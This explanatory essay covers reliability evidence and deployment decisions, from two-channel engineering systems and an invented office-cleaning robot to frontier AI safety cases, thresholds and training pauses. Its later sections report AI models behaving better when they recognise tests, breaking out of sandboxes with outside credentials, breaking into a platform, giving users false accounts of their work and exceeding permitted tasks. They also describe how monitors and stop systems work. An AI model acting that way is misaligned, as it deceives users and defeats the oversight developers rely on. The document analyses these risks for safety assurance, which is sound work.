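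Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, combine the two kinds of claim. They consider a system with two channels, either of which can shut down a reactor. Channel A is complex, so engineers can only estimate how often it fails. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in a way that matters. They show that

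chance that the system fails on a demand ≤ (chance that A fails) × (chance that B is imperfect)

The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does. The system then fails exactly when A fails and B is imperfect. They can multiply the chances of these two events because whether B has a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives. They couldn't multiply the failure chances of two complex channels, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed, because a difficult demand makes both more likely to fail.

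This assumes that the engineers know both chances. In practice they have to estimate them, and the same mistake could spoil both estimates, for example if everyone has misunderstood when the reactor needs to shut down. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for the chance of a problem common to both channels:

C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

In their example, A fails on 1 demand in 1,000, B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, and C is 1 in 100,000:

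0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00002

The system therefore fails on at most about 1 demand in 50,000. Engineers would need about 230,000 tests without a failure to support that figure with 99% confidence by testing alone. They need about 4,600 to support A's figure of 1 in 1,000. The comparison is rough because the formula uses the assessors' average estimates rather than confidence bounds, but it shows how much a well-understood backup adds to a moderate number of tests.

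Half of the final figure comes from C. If engineers made both channels ten times better, the product would fall to 1 in 10 million, but the system's figure would still be slightly above 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby mention an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005 because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault in the computer that moved the fuel kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate, simple device monitored the fuel level and could raise an alarm, but because of a mistake at a higher level, another computer ignored that alarm unless both fuel computers had failed.

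The figure for B is also hard to justify. Engineers can point to a mathematical proof, but the proof may start from the wrong requirements. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* supports the figure with the operating record of earlier, similar systems, but engineers must again judge which systems count as similar.

An engineer may also have to give up some performance to get a part she can understand. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, apply this idea to programs that must finish each calculation before a deadline. The longest time seen in tests can't exceed the true worst case, but a time calculated from a model of the program and the processor can, often by a lot. A simpler model usually gives a more pessimistic time, but engineers can be more confident that it is right. Burns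 and Littlewood therefore give the simple channel only the essential tasks, so that it will meet its deadlines even if those tasks take as long as the pessimistic estimate.

The garbage robot's hot-bumper switch could serve as its simple channel. Suppose the robot pushes something against a heater on 1 night in 200, and its engineer thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that the switch has a design fault. By the product rule, the robot does this and the switch fails to stop it on at most 1 night in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. This bound doesn't cover mistakes that affect both channels, such as a wrong figure for the temperature at which rubbish catches fire. The switch may also stop the robot at harmless warm radiators, which would leave some floors dirtier.

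She can't protect the researchers' notes this way, because no simple device can identify a valuable piece of paper the way a switch can detect heat. The danger must be easy to detect for an opaque machine to have a backup that might be perfect.

### Looking inside AI models

Most of the harm an AI model can do with words is hard to detect, so some developers look for partial explanations of how the model works. Interpretability researchers search a network's internal activity for patterns that correspond to recognisable ideas, then alter those patterns to see how the model's behaviour changes.

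In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic reported a trial of this approach in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would get high scores from an automated grader, including silly things like adding chocolate to recipes. Four teams who didn't know this had to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The result supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model.

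Anthropic later used such methods to assess a model before releasing it. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes how researchers looked for internal patterns related to being in a test, and suppressed them. The model then behaved badly more often in some tests, which suggests that it had done well partly because it recognised the tests. This isn't conclusive, because a pattern that researchers label "being tested" may have other functions in the network that suppressing it also disrupts.

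Researchers can so far explain only a small part of what language models do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they were studying a simplified stand-in for the model. They also found that a model's account of its reasoning can be wrong. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the approximate sum while another computed the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

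Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in May 2025 that interpretability methods won't reliably find deceptive AI. The methods make errors, and researchers have no good way to tell how much they miss. Finding a pattern linked to deception is useful, but a model may still be deceptive if researchers find none. Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability alongside ordinary tests, because the two may miss different things. But Littlewood and Rushby's product rule doesn't apply to that combination, because nobody can yet claim that an interpretability check may be perfect.

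## When is the evidence good enough to deploy?

The garbage robot's engineer still has to tell her client whether to switch it on. In tests, the robot came across 1,000 valuable papers and threw none away. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm losing a paper would do and on what the client would do without the robot.

### One test, two verdicts

Suppose a clean office is worth $60 a night to the client, each lost paper costs $500, and the robot will come across 50 valuable papers a night. (These numbers, and all others for the robot below, are invented. The building is busier than the earlier one, where the robot met 50 a week.)

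A cautious client asks how bad the robot could be, given its test. By the rule of three, the 95% bound on its loss rate is 3 in 1,000, so the losses could cost

50 × 0.003 × $500 = $75 a night

This is more than the cleaning is worth, so he waits.

Another client asks what the losses will be on average. For this she needs a prior, and she chooses the uniform one, in which every loss rate is equally plausible. After n papers without a loss, the chance that the robot loses the next one is then 1/(n + 2). Her estimate is

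50 × 1/1,002 × $500 ≈ $25 a night

The robot would leave her about $35 a night better off, so she deploys it.

Neither client has made a mistake. The robot pays for itself as long as it loses no more than 0.24% of the papers, or about 1 in 417. A robot exactly that bad would have about a 9% chance of passing the test, and the cautious client wants that chance to be 5% or less. The other client also calculates a 9% chance that the robot is worse than break-even. She accepts that risk because on average she would lose about $25 a night in those cases and gain about $41 a night in the other 91%.

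More papers without a loss bring both estimates down.

| Papers tested, none lost | Nightly losses at the 95% bound | Average nightly losses, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | $300 | $99 |
| 500 | $150 | $50 |
| 1,000 | $75 | $25 |
| 1,250 | $60 | $20 |

At about 1,250 papers, the bound reaches $60 and both clients are willing to deploy. The 250 extra papers take only five nights, but the client who goes by averages would still think them not worth the delay. Waiting costs her about $175, and only three or more losses among the extra papers would change her mind, which has less than a 1% chance under her prior.

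Her weak point is the prior. Someone whose prior already counted two lost papers would calculate average losses of $75 from the same test. The cautious client has two weak points. He relies on 95%, a convention unrelated to the price of a paper, and he ignores how much he would gain from a good robot. Going by averages is probably better for a company that makes many small decisions like this one, provided it can defend its priors, but it is less reassuring for a company that a single bad outcome could ruin.

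Both clients need more evidence when the stakes are higher. If each paper cost $5,000, the cautious client would want about 12,500 papers without a loss, and the other would want about 4,200.

The decision depends just as much on what the robot would replace. The $60 figure assumes that the floor would otherwise stay dirty, but the client may already pay $60 a night for a cleaner who bins one valuable paper in 500, which costs him another $50 a night. A robot that cleaned equally well would save him $110 a night, so even the cautious client should replace her after 1,000 papers. Dong and colleagues suggest setting safety targets for learning systems similarly, by asking whether the system is overall at least as safe as the people or conventional machines it would replace.

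### Starting small

The engineer can deploy the robot in only part of the building. Suppose the corridors and canteen account for $20 of the $60 but for only 5 of the 50 valuable papers. If the robot cleans only those areas, the 95% bound on its losses is $7.50 a night, and both clients would deploy it.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, expects that many applications will need such restrictions. He treats a safety requirement as a contract, under which the system must provide certain guarantees whenever its surroundings meet certain assumptions. If developers can't find enough evidence for the contract, they can narrow the assumptions. But then someone has to ensure they hold, for example by keeping the doors of the research offices shut at night.

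In a staged release, each stage supplies evidence for the next. Suppose the client has 20 similar buildings and the robot loses no papers at any stage.

| Stage | Buildings | Nights | Papers so far, including tests | Nightly losses per building at the 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | none | none | 1,000 | $75 |
| First | 1 | 20 | 2,000 | $37.50 |
| Second | 5 | 20 | 7,000 | $10.71 |
| Third | 20 | 20 | 27,000 | $2.78 |

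If the robot is as bad as the first bound allows, the first stage would cost the client $15 a night more than the cleaning is worth, or $300 over 20 nights. Starting in all 20 buildings at once would cost him $6,000 over the same period.

This works only if the early buildings resemble the later ones, so a head office with unusually tidy staff would be a bad place to start. The robot also has to stay the same, because its earlier results don't automatically apply to a retrained version. And 20 nights won't reveal a fault that appears when the sensors wear out in the second year.

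### Deciding in advance when to stop

Before the first stage, the engineer should write down what would make her withdraw the robot. For example, she might withdraw it if it loses two of the first 1,000 papers it handles in use.

| True loss rate | Average nightly losses | Chance that the rule stops the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | $12.50 | 9% |
| 1 in 417 | $60 | 69% |
| 1 in 200 | $125 | 96% |

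The worst of these robots would lose its second paper after eight nights on average, so the rule would usually limit the damage to $1,000. A rule like this depends on people noticing and reporting losses. If the researchers report only half of them, the chance of stopping the worst robot falls from 96% to 71%.

A rule gives very little protection if the team can rewrite it after each loss. A team that has spent a year on a robot can usually find a reason why a loss doesn't count, such as that the paper was crumpled or had been left next to the wastepaper basket. The team may also be tempted to make a small adjustment and start counting again. A robot that loses 3 papers in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 papers without a loss. If the team makes ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%, even if the adjustments achieve nothing.

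A simple backup can reduce the cost of each mistake, even if the robot makes just as many. For example, the client can keep for a week everything the robot picks up. If retrieving a paper takes $20 of somebody's time, the bound on losses after the original test falls from $75 to $3 a night. If a quarter of the owners don't look in time, the average cost per lost paper is $140 and the bound is $21, still well below $60. This assumes that the papers aren't ruined during the week by drink spilling from cans in the same bin.

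### When nobody can afford to learn from failure

All these methods allow for some failures during testing. Suppose instead that the robot could start a fire that does $50 million of damage, so the first sign of a problem would be a burnt-out building. To keep the average loss below $60 a night, the chance of a fire has to be below about 1 in 830,000 a night. By the rule of three, the engineer would need 2.5 million nights without a fire to show this, which would take about 340 years in 20 buildings.

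Learning in use also fails when a harm that would have been easy to prevent can't be undone. A developer that publishes the weights of an AI model can't recall the copies. A drug that causes cancer after twenty years may have reached millions of people before anyone notices. In such cases, the evidence that would trigger a stop rule comes too late to prevent the harm.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz draws a related distinction between limited and unbounded damage. He would accept some damage to outsiders from a company's AI training runs if it stayed well within the company's ability to pay and the company did pay. He considers unbounded damage, such as wrecking the internet, potentially a very different matter. But a developer has to show in advance which kind it is dealing with, and a record of small accidents doesn't establish how large the next one could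 be.

### Safety cases

In some industries, a developer that can't rely on test results alone has to write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

The garbage robot's safety case might claim that the robot is safe enough to clean the corridors and canteen for a year. More specific claims would support this one, each with its own evidence. The tests are evidence that the robot rarely takes valuable papers, and a trial of the storage bin is evidence that owners can get their papers back. The design of the hot-bumper switch is evidence that the robot won't push litter against heaters for long, and a locked door is evidence that it will stay out of the offices. If one of these claims fails, a reader can see what else fails with it.

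Burton argues that a measured failure rate isn't enough to justify deployment, partly because nobody fully knows what conditions a car will meet on the road or how often. The safety requirement may also involve more than a rate. A car can safely miss a pedestrian in a single camera image, but not in a long run of consecutive images, so one system can be much more dangerous than another with the same error rate. He therefore wants developers to add evidence about the model's particular weaknesses and about how well the rest of the system catches the model's errors.

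Aurora, an American self-driving truck company, published the outline of its safety case in 2021. The main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. To support it, Aurora has to show that a truck drives proficiently when everything works, stays safe when something breaks, and copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. Aurora also has to show that it corrects the safety problems it finds and that it is trustworthy as a company. Road tests and simulations can support the claims about driving, but they provide little evidence of whether managers listen to bad news.

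Aurora completed a version of this case for the route between Dallas and Houston and began running driverless trucks there in spring 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, which was concerned about prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora maintained that its trucks didn't need anyone on board. A safety case that satisfies the company that wrote it may not satisfy others who share the risk.

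Nancy Leveson, who worked with Knight to test whether separately written programs fail independently, is a prominent critic of safety cases. In 2011 she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will overlook or explain away the rest. She would rather they try to show that it is dangerous.

The Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, is the standard example. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. A recent safety case for the aircraft had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

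Defenders can answer that a written argument at least gives critics something definite to attack. Some engineers now make criticism part of the argument by listing every reason they can think of to doubt a claim, then looking for evidence that removes the doubt. This is an improvement, but it helps most when the critics have enough time and access, and nothing to gain from a launch.

### How AI developers use tests

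*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Most developers have so far relied more on thresholds. They name a dangerous capability, test whether a model has it, and promise stronger safeguards if it does. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies.

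OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model with Critical capability could open up unprecedented new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well. Tests can help show what a model is capable of, but somebody has to decide how small a risk must be before tests can show that it is sufficiently small.

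Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows how test results enter a release decision. Anthropic classifies a model as CB-1 if it could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and as CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It placed Opus 5.5 in CB-1. Across the tests, the model differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1, and it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model out of CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the biological safeguards it already used on similar models. The tests therefore influenced which safeguards Anthropic used more than whether it released the model.

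Anthropic also restricts who can use some models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos, which refuses less in biology and cybersecurity. This is like keeping the robot in the corridors, and it relies on the vetting and on safeguards that users can't get around.

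### Estimates close to a threshold

Comparing each model only with the last one can hide a large change made in small steps. Mowshowitz raises this problem in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which discusses the models Anthropic released in November. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision. The question is fair, because it is hard to show that a model has crossed a threshold that has no number.

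Anthropic's test for AI research is more definite. It is met when AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own development. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3. Of the garbage robot's two clients, the one who goes by the best estimate would say that Anthropic is just under the threshold, while the cautious one couldn't rule out that it has crossed it. Mowshowitz sides with the cautious client, but his case isn't conclusive, because METR's estimate was for another internal model, which he considers close to Mythos 5.2 in ability.

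OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that the company's coming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattack capability. In August, OpenAI applied its strictest security without waiting for proof. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards.

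Even precise measurements may not settle whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. If the scenarios were independent, the Wilson interval for the newer model would run from 2.4% to 4.0%, so chance would not explain the improvement. But the model also said it suspected it was being tested more often than earlier models did, except for its counterpart Fable 5.2, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

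Anthropic uses something closer to a safety case for the danger that a model secretly pursues its own aims. One of the eight main claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe, pervasive, undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, its knowledge of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of those models. These arguments seem stronger together than any one alone, but they are not independent. If models are better at concealment than Anthropic believes, both its experience of earlier models and its assessment of the current ones could mislead it. The report lists such hidden abilities, and undetected awareness of tests, among its limitations.

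In the same report, dated August 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

### Permission to train

Those incidents, and the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, exposed a weakness in testing before release, because the models did harm while their developers were still testing them. A developer therefore needs some evidence that a model is safe before it can run the tests that would provide further evidence.

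On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

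OpenAI's guidelines include several rules that a developer can fix in advance. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they set thresholds that block a run if the model recognises tests too often, but they cover only this stage of training and not deployment. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would each have a veto, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. OpenAI also wants people to write down their dissent and imagine how the run might fail, which partly answers Leveson's criticism.

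Mowshowitz thinks the list would be a great improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He is uneasy about relying on a list of known dangers. MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, states this worry more strongly in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, arguing that developers should expect outcomes nobody could have put on a list.

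The Alignment Forum post *openai has already ended an internal pause* argues that even if OpenAI's committees follow their process perfectly, outsiders learn nothing, because the company has never published the standard they apply. The post calls on companies to publish their criteria before each decision. The garbage robot's stop rule also needs to be published in advance, for the same reason.

### The model OpenAI held back

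On the day it published these guidelines, OpenAI also said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had been more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes gave users a false account of what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

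This decision was comparatively easy to make on test evidence. OpenAI could compare the new model with the old one, and tests are more reliable for that than for estimating how often either model would misbehave in use. Waiting also had relatively little downside, because customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old.

OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and release later versions, which will be harder to judge. If it keeps adjusting the model until the model passes the same tests, passing will be weaker evidence, as it is for the robot team that allows itself ten attempts. OpenAI will need new tests for the version it finally chooses, as does the engineer who picks the best of 20 controllers.

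### From October to the end of November

OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of them got limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October with the models kept offline, according to The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), by November the company required an approved safety case for any research job in which a model acts as an agent. A central system called Control Room can stop a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to the models, as engineers expect of a good simple backup. The 35 seconds start only once a person or a monitoring program has decided to stop the job. In August, OpenAI was aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors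 detecting a problem, and then gave its teams another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could have an hour to do a great deal of damage before the decision to stop it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out a staged release in which a model moves from isolated research to use by employees and then to the public, with a safety review before each step. Evidence from one stage applies only partly to the next, since employees and the public use a model differently.

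ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside firms, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, examine its models and safeguards. Apollo will check, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such behavior. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they don't get the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

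On 30 November, both companies called for more evidence before training begins. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay, and proposed a law requiring risk assessments before training or internal use.

OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers could raise these limits as their safeguards improve. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggests setting common benchmarks using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is easy to measure, but developers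 would still have to find the level at which monitoring stops working. They can't find it just by testing models that are still easy to monitor.
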